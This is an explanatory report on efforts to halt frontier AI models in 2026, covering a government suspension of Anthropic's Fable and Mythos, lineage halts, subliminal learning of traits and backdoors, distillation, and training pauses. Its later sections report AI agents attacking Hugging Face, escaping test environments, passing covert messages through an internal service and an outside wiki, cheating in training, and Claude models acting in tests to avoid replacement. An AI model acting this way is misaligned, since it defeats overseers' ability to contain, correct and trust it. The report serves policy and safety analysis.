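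*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic could have disabled Fable at any time but did so only when the law left it no choice. This suggests that a government with a credible legal threat can make an unwilling developer stop.

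Withdrawing access involved Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offered the models through their cloud platforms, as well as Anthropic's own website. Other firms had also connected the models to their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for such customers, advised them to look for every place where their systems might still call a suspended model. A program might use an alias, a second name for the same model, or reach it through another vendor that continued to route requests there. A forgotten connection just produces an error if every operator has disabled the model, but if one leaves it running, the model can still be used through that operator's machines.

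The restoration began on 26 June, when the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at over 100. The restrictions on Fable did not change, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because the government could identify everyone who would have access to it.

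The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, Anthropic restored Fable on its own services. It had to re-enable the model separately on the three cloud platforms. By then it had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before release.

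### The law behind the order

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which mainly governs what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is-informed" letter to notify a company privately that a transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

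Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the Anthropic letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this risk as the reason for acting.

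Lawyers mainly doubted whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, with no transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

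One of the government's two possible replies was that a foreign laboratory with access can use distillation to acquire some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this would persuade a court. The export rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from their definition of a release to a foreign national, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

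The other reply was that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought this argument and the rules on weights gave the order a plausible legal framework. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, and dangerous answers justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters don't block them.

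The order was also very broad. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered Canadian office workers as well as Chinese spies. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

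The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases by frontier companies. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

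Members of Congress from both parties questioned how BIS had issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

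A letter removed two frontier models from worldwide use in one evening, which is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to be able to halt a model quickly. The episode is less encouraging about how well officials will decide when to use this power. An "is-informed" letter needs no published standard of danger, so officials could use one to suppress a dangerous model or to punish a company that the administration dislikes. Some observers suspected punishment in this case because Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon.

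### Wanting to switch a model off

Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers can have come to depend on it. GPT-4o had been one of ChatGPT's main models for over a year when OpenAI removed it from the service in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Users protested immediately. Some preferred its writing style or had organised their work around it, and others said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would be able to use it again, and it returned within a week.

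OpenAI switched GPT-4o off without trouble but was unwilling to keep it off. The comparison with a dangerous model is imperfect, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and did not claim that anyone was at risk. Many users would presumably accept an emergency withdrawal more calmly. But the evidence of danger may be technical, secret or disputed, as it was with Fable, and people who feel attached to a model may not believe it.

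Businesses have more practical reasons to object. A company that has tested its software with one model can't assume that another will behave the same way, and it may have promised its own customers a level of service. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the possibility of the government turning off its models at will made those plans less certain. Rozenshtein thought the government also had reason to end the suspension quickly, because a long ban on a frontier model might weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Both the government and the company that carried out the halt therefore wanted it to be short.

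One proposal for making a halt easier to accept is for the operator to keep a "safe fallback", an older, weaker model, and switch customers to it when the main one causes concern. A hospital would lose some accuracy or speed but keep its service, so the person deciding whether to halt would have less to lose. By the earlier arithmetic, if a fallback cuts the cost of a pause from $1 million to $200,000, pausing becomes worthwhile once the chance of a real breach reaches 0.4 per cent.

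Anthropic already sends individual requests that Fable's filters block to Opus 4.8 instead. A fallback could replace a whole model in the same way, but only with preparation. Customers would need to test their software with the fallback beforehand, and Greenberg Traurig warns that switching may require another review of data-handling rules, commitments to customers and industry regulations. The operator would also need enough chips to run the weaker model for everyone at short notice, though stopping the stronger model would free up the chips it was using.

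Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model lacks the fault that caused the halt. If developers built both models from the same flawed data, or used one to train the other, both may have the fault. The weaker model may also be capable enough to do the same harm. A fallback does little for customers who bought the stronger model for work that nothing else can do. These customers will press hardest for its return, and there may be more of them as models improve.

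### What stops and what remains

When every step succeeds, halting a model prevents further harm from the instances its operator controls. OpenAI's manual stop ended the September run, and the June suspension stopped anyone from using Fable through Anthropic to look for vulnerabilities. This may be enough when a model misbehaves on its developer's own machines or when ordinary customers misuse it.

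The June suspension did much less to remove the ability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. An attacker who lost Fable on 12 June could have used any of these instead. However, Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its tests concerned only one report. Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. A halt did remove that rarer ability, but only until a competitor caught up.

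Halting a model also leaves its weights intact, so Anthropic, or anyone who had stolen a copy, could have restarted Fable on any day before 1 July.

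## What remains after a model is switched off?

Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back a day after the government lifted its controls because it had never deleted the weights. Deleting them would have permanently removed the model from Anthropic's own machines. But copies, fine-tuned versions, models trained on its outputs and successors built from it can all keep running after the original is gone, some of them on computers the developer doesn't know about.

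### Weights in storage

Developers have reasons to keep the models they retire. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is safety. Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes retiring models more gently will make this less likely. Some customers also prefer an old model to its replacement, and researchers can learn from comparing the two. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

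Anthropic normally stores its retired models but doesn't keep them available to the public, because storage is cheap and public access is expensive. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model on the company's website, and programmers can ask for access. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make other past models public again at some point.

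OpenAI also kept the weights of Internal Model 1, the research model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, and quarantined them, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Keeping the weights makes sense for an investigation, since nobody can run further tests on a deleted model. But a thief could load them, and so could a future manager who thought the decision to switch the model off was too cautious. As worded, Anthropic's promise covers dangerous models as well as harmless ones. It doesn't oblige the company to run them, so it is compatible with a lineage halt, but the halt lasts only as long as people keep the weights secure and choose not to use them.

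### What counts as the same model?

Anyone who wants to stop a model and its descendants first has to specify which model they mean. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are two products made from one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. An order that named only Fable 5.2 would leave the same weights running as Mythos 5.2, while one that covered the weights would stop both products, even if the problem lay in Fable's safeguards.

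Names can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. A business that had stopped using Claude for safety reasons and moved to Kimi might still have been using Claude without knowing it.

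Defining a model by its exact weights, the numbers in its file, would be precise but useless, because one more step of training changes them and would create a legally new model. Behaviour isn't a reliable guide either, because the same weights can be dangerous in a laboratory but fairly well behaved in a product. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

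Ancestry is probably the best criterion, though it comes in degrees. A model that starts from another's weights is plainly its descendant. One that learned from a few thousand of the other's answers is more distantly related, and if an older model only helped write the training software, it is hard to say whether the new one belongs to the family at all. OpenAI refers to a training run that "contributed to" Internal Model 1, which suggests that even a developer with complete records can't always describe a model's origins as a single line of descent.

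### Fine-tuned versions

Customers often fine-tune models with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the original model's weight tables and stays fixed during training. Training instead adjusts B and A, two much thinner tables of width r, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in W₀.

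The correction does nothing without the original weights, W₀. When customers fine-tune a model through its developer's service, both parts normally stay on servers that the developer controls, so withdrawing the original also stops every fine-tuned version. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has both parts and can merge them into one file, rename it and pass it on. The original developer may never learn that the file exists.

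### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. If a developer discovers a flaw in the larger model, filtering out every output that shows the flaw may not be enough to make the rest safe to use. Research on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, gives some reason for this doubt.

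In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about the animal. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the teacher's more often than it did before fine-tuning.

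Nief and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model. They used 10,000 number sequences for each student, then asked it 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. With the model's default instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent.

A flawed model in a real laboratory would have acquired its flaw in training, not from an instruction. That difference doesn't make the filter work, because the effect also occurs with teachers fine-tuned to have the trait, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The effect also extends beyond preferences for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) passed from teacher to student in the same way.

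Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from that starting point. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this movement with Δ is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction. It equals η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction. The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because Δ is then not the difference between its weights and the teacher's.

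*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that this reasoning assumes a single training step. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more concrete mechanism, in which the instruction to love owls acts much like a fixed quantity added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns to add something similar. When the researchers removed that quantity from the teacher but kept the instruction, most of the transfer disappeared.

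Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside experiments. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It vanished when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, and mostly vanished when the test instructions differed from those used in training. The wolf figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when they left the instructions out.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a teacher model's preference for an animal could transfer to students when the researchers adjusted all the weights. They worked mostly with Pythia-160M, a very small model, and compared students with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the chosen animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage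 points. When the two had different starting weights and had been pretrained on data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Transfer therefore did not require a shared origin, but it was much more common and much stronger with one.

Sharing the teacher's origin made less difference when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text, and Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared it. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, but outsiders usually see only the text, so a developer's own distilled models seem most likely to inherit a hidden trait.

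Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can also acquire misaligned behaviour this way, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, however, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that they can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has only become more likely to mention the animal. Even so, the results are strong enough that a developer shouldn't assume a flawed model's outputs are clean because they look clean, especially if it plans to train a closely related model on them.

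A developer that already knows about the flaw can at least test the student model for it. Unnoticed flaws are harder to detect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that earlier detection methods all require the investigator to know which trait to look for.

### Repair, rewind or start again

After OpenAI stopped the run of 20 September, it had to decide how much of the model to keep. It could have repaired the model and carried on, or returned to a version saved before the trouble began. It chose to start a new run, which TechSpot reports will include additional alignment improvements.

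Continuing the training would have been cheapest, but it might have taught the model to hide the fault instead of removing it. Rewinding keeps the work done before the fault appeared. According to the blog thezvi, Anthropic had to rewind the training of Mythos after an alignment mistake. Rewinding works best when the developer knows when the fault appeared. In a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. When a fault grows gradually, there is no obvious point to return to. Starting again avoids having to choose one, but the developer must pay for the compute twice.

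Even a fresh training run keeps anything that went wrong in pretraining if it starts from the same pretrained weights. If it reuses the same tasks and rewards, reinforcement learning may teach the new model the same habits. This is a practical concern because OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication in July began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together, and that training then reinforced some of the cheating.

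The tests had a similar influence. The cybersecurity evaluation that led to the attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A different model that was equally unwilling to give up on an impossible task might well have looked for answers in the same places.

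OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. If this works, it will probably do more to keep the fault out of later models than discarding one set of weights would. In August, thezvi noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had also reverted other models exposed to the message board.

### Notes for later instances

Agents can leave things behind outside their weights. In one case, agents wrote files into an internal OpenAI service meant for distributing software packages, at first mostly as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the files and began to reply, which turned the service into a message board. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service for security reasons, which happened to erase the board. By 8 July agents running the same model had found a new way to leave messages there, and others were reading them.

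Erasing the notes achieved little because the model that wrote them was still running. If the instances had been stopped but the notes left in place, any later instance with access could have continued their work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also left information on an outside wiki, where it could outlast them. A thorough lineage halt therefore includes a search for what the instances wrote, including on other people's websites.

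### Models trained by rivals

A developer can at least examine its own records, but it has far less control over models that competitors have trained on its outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, it had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

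Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), support the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies' account has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out before August 2025.

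*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports the view of Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to kick away the ladder behind it. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Whether or not Alibaba was entitled to the exchanges with Claude, switching Claude off would not remove what Alibaba's Qwen models had already learned from them.

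Saved conversations with a model also remain after it is switched off. Anthropic reports that some laboratories buy transcripts of conversations with American models from resellers, so developers can train new models on a withdrawn model's answers for as long as someone keeps the transcripts.

Anthropic's own research found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the student. The hidden traits that can pass through subliminal learning are a smaller worry here, because a rival usually starts from different weights and sees only text.

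A model's data may be used to train other models soon after its release, though it can be hard to be sure that this has happened. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, when Fable had been open to the public for only about two and a half weeks in total, including the three days before its suspension. If the agencies are right, that short release was enough for Moonshot to produce a new model trained partly on Fable's data.

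But *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that distillation from Claude clearly explains part of K3's performance but nowhere near all of it, since the model is also very large. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 lagged far behind frontier models in an independent British test of hacking ability, which is the ability that had alarmed the US government in June. Fable's cybersecurity filters may have kept Moonshot from copying much of that ability.

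### Published and stolen weights

Moonshot then published K3's weights. Anthropic could never have withdrawn K3, and now Moonshot couldn't either. A publisher can take down the download page, change the licence and ask everyone to delete the file, but it can't delete the copies on other people's disks. A car manufacturer can recall faulty brakes because it can trace many of the owners, who generally want working brakes. People can download a model without registering, and those who want it for an attack don't want to give it up. If 10,000 people had copies and 99 per cent deleted theirs, 100 copies would remain, any of which could supply the next 10,000 users.

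Asking holders to delete a model can still do some good. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Few people own hardware that can run such a large model at a useful speed, so most would rent access from a hosting company. If the large hosts stopped offering it, casual use would fall sharply. A criminal group or a government with its own cluster could keep running it, and one such holder may be enough for the gravest kinds of misuse. Publishing a corrected version has the same limitation, because nobody has to install it.

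Stolen weights are equally hard to recall, and the developer may not know about the theft. A complete recovery is conceivable if there is only one thief, but the thief could return the file and keep a copy.

### Who has to act

A developer can carry out a lineage halt alone as long as it holds the only copy of the model and nobody outside has trained on the model's outputs. It stops the instances, locks away or deletes the weights, withdraws the models it distilled from them, and removes the model's outputs from future training data. This depends on records of which model produced which data, and a developer without them will have to guess.

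Once other people have copies or derivatives of a model, stopping it requires every holder to act, and the developer can't list them all. The developer can close suspicious accounts and ask hosting companies for help. A government can compel the holders it finds on its territory to act, but reaching the rest would take international control of published weights.

Unlike halting one model, a successful lineage halt prevents a known flaw from passing into the developer's next models. It also ends the threat from uncontrolled copies if people find every copy. That is realistic for a model that never left the developer's premises, but not for a published one. If a model was stolen, nobody could be sure that every copy had been found.

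Switching off one model does not affect an unrelated model with the same fault. TechSpot notes that Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into three organisations. If OpenAI had erased Internal Model 1 and every model descended from it, those agents would have been unaffected, because their behaviour came from Anthropic's training.

A developer could try to catch more affected models by defining the lineage more broadly, to include models that share tasks, data or software with the flawed one. But companies use each generation of models to write code and training data for the next, so almost every model a company has in development descends from the flawed one to some degree. Stopping more distantly related models therefore brings the company closer to halting its whole training programme.

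## What happens when one developer halts its training programme?

A frontier developer does at least six kinds of work and can stop any of them while continuing the rest. It pretrains new models, improves them with reinforcement learning, and tests them, often by letting them run code and use software tools. Its staff use new models before customers do, partly for research on later ones. It releases finished models to the public. Its researchers also look for better algorithms and data, mostly through experiments much smaller than a full training run.

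Stopping one kind of work can leave the risks from another in place. A company that stops releasing models may still run a powerful one internally, and a company that stops pretraining can keep making its existing models more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore assigns a different safeguard to each stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. None of the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 covered all six kinds of work.

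### Four halts in 2026

| Halt | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned RL run; some research and testing with tools | Smaller training runs and evaluations; sales of existing models | Two weeks for RL on the latest models, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, announced around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Sales of existing models | Several weeks |
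| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training of the most capable models | Safety research; sales of existing models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models; capabilities research with each new frontier model for its first 14 days | Other research; use and sales of existing models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

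OpenAI had two reasons for its first halt. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. Then on 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

Straight after the attack, OpenAI paused every run on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the rest of the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The two-week pause applied to RL, and the announcement mentions no pause in pretraining. On 18 August, the largest planned RL run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Safety and alignment research had priority for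 the new, better isolated environments.

OpenAI put no figure on its losses, writing only of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Before starting the largest run, it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Anthropic disclosed a similar halt about two weeks later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was on the live internet. The company built a system that blocks apparent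 attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

OpenAI halted training for the second time after the escape of 20 September. Eight days into the halt, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries, which is a full argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. It resumed training three days after publishing these guidelines.

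OpenAI published a fuller account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. It describes training and testing environments with no internet connection, several layers of isolation around them, and an exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked those barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that are supposed to contain whatever runs on them), new paths to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these holes and disclosed them, but less so that there were so many kinds to find three months after the Hugging Face attack.

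Unlike these three halts, Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, according to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym quotes. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up.

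The 14-day wait covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Staff could still use a new model for safety research or office work during the wait.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't mind, though a single day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks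 of the year would achieve about as much as 92 weeks did before.

### How six weeks become three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much the six-week November delay will slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The median is about 6 per cent of the delay, or an hour and a half for each day.

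The group's model represents AI research as a feedback loop. Researchers and their AI systems run experiments that lead to better algorithms. These produce more capable AI, which speeds up the next round of research. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters compare when AI reaches some milestone with and without the policy. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so they try a wide range of values and report the median result.

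Lifland's estimate depends on the assumption that Anthropic delays the pretraining run "while not stopping R&D". Its researchers keep finding better algorithms during the six weeks, and the January run can use them, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Meanwhile, the company can continue to improve its existing models through RL, and those models continue to help with research. The company loses the extra help that the delayed model would have given.

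Suppose the delayed model would make research 6 per cent faster than the existing models do. Going without it for 42 days sets progress back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. The 6 per cent is invented to match the forecast's median, but it illustrates how much the forecast implies one new pretrained model is worth. If the model would make research 50 per cent faster, the same delay would set progress back by 21 days.

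The effect of delaying pretraining therefore depends on how much progress still relies on it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that developers already have a pretrained model good enough for later training alone to turn it into an AI that can automate AI research. But they are responding to a graph from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that shows pretraining improving at an accelerating rate over the past year. If AI's usefulness to researchers also comes from those gains, a delay to pretraining should set progress back by more than three days.

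Larsen and colleagues also warn that when a limit on pretraining ends, a company that has kept improving its algorithms can apply all its unused discoveries at once and return to something close to its earlier path. They call this stock of discoveries an overhang. Somebody may also leak or steal the discoveries before the limit ends, which would speed up a competitor. Larsen and colleagues still favour such limits, because a delay followed by a rush is only harmful overall if the rush does more damage than the extra time did good.

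The 14-day wait is only a third as long, but Lifland expects it to achieve more if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and get a delay of 37 days for superintelligence, a later milestone.

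It may seem odd that a wait of two weeks can cause a delay of four or five. The reason is that the wait recurs with every new model and acts directly on the feedback loop. As a much simpler model than the forecasters', let capability C grow in proportion to the capability of the models that researchers are using. Without a wait,

dC/dt = rC(t)

and suppose that r makes capability double every 60 days. With a wait of 14 days, researchers are always using the models of two weeks ago:

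dC/dt = rC(t − 14)

Steady growth at a rate g then requires g = re^(−14g), which gives a doubling time of about 69 days, nine days longer than before. After three doublings, AI is therefore 27 days behind where it would have been.

The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström, who considers the promise hopelessly inadequate, optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by 12 weeks only if research stopped during each one.

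These forecasts estimate the time until dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic said it was delaying to improve security and alignment. Six extra weeks of work on protecting the weights are worth having even if the date of superintelligence barely moves, especially if a foreign government would try hard to steal the next model. But the forecasts weaken Amodei's claim about how much Anthropic is sacrificing. If Anthropic keeps up its research and starts in January with better algorithms, it will fall behind its competitors by much less than six weeks.

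### Promises to stop

In each of these cases, a company halted when it saw fit. Developers had earlier tried to commit themselves in advance. Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Some people in AI safety doubted early on that the company would ever pause.

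OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained a similar promise. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August 2026, as Astra seemed to be approaching that level, OpenAI was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may be stricter, and OpenAI did stop much of its work on Astra. But a promise is worth less if the company can revise it when it first applies.

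Anthropic removed its commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that a company could not reach the highest levels of security without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still includes a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

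RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument about competitors with a company that sees about an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it develops AI quickly itself, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of things going well, unless it changes what the others do. To extend the example, suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95 per cent, and a halt by this company would bring one about with probability q. Stopping then gives a chance of 0.60 + 0.35q, which is better than 0.80 only if q is above about 0.57, and few executives could honestly put it that high.

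The 80 per cent figure is the weak point in this argument, because every developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If two developers both believe this, each will conclude that it must keep training because of the other, and at least one of them is wrong about how their standards compare.

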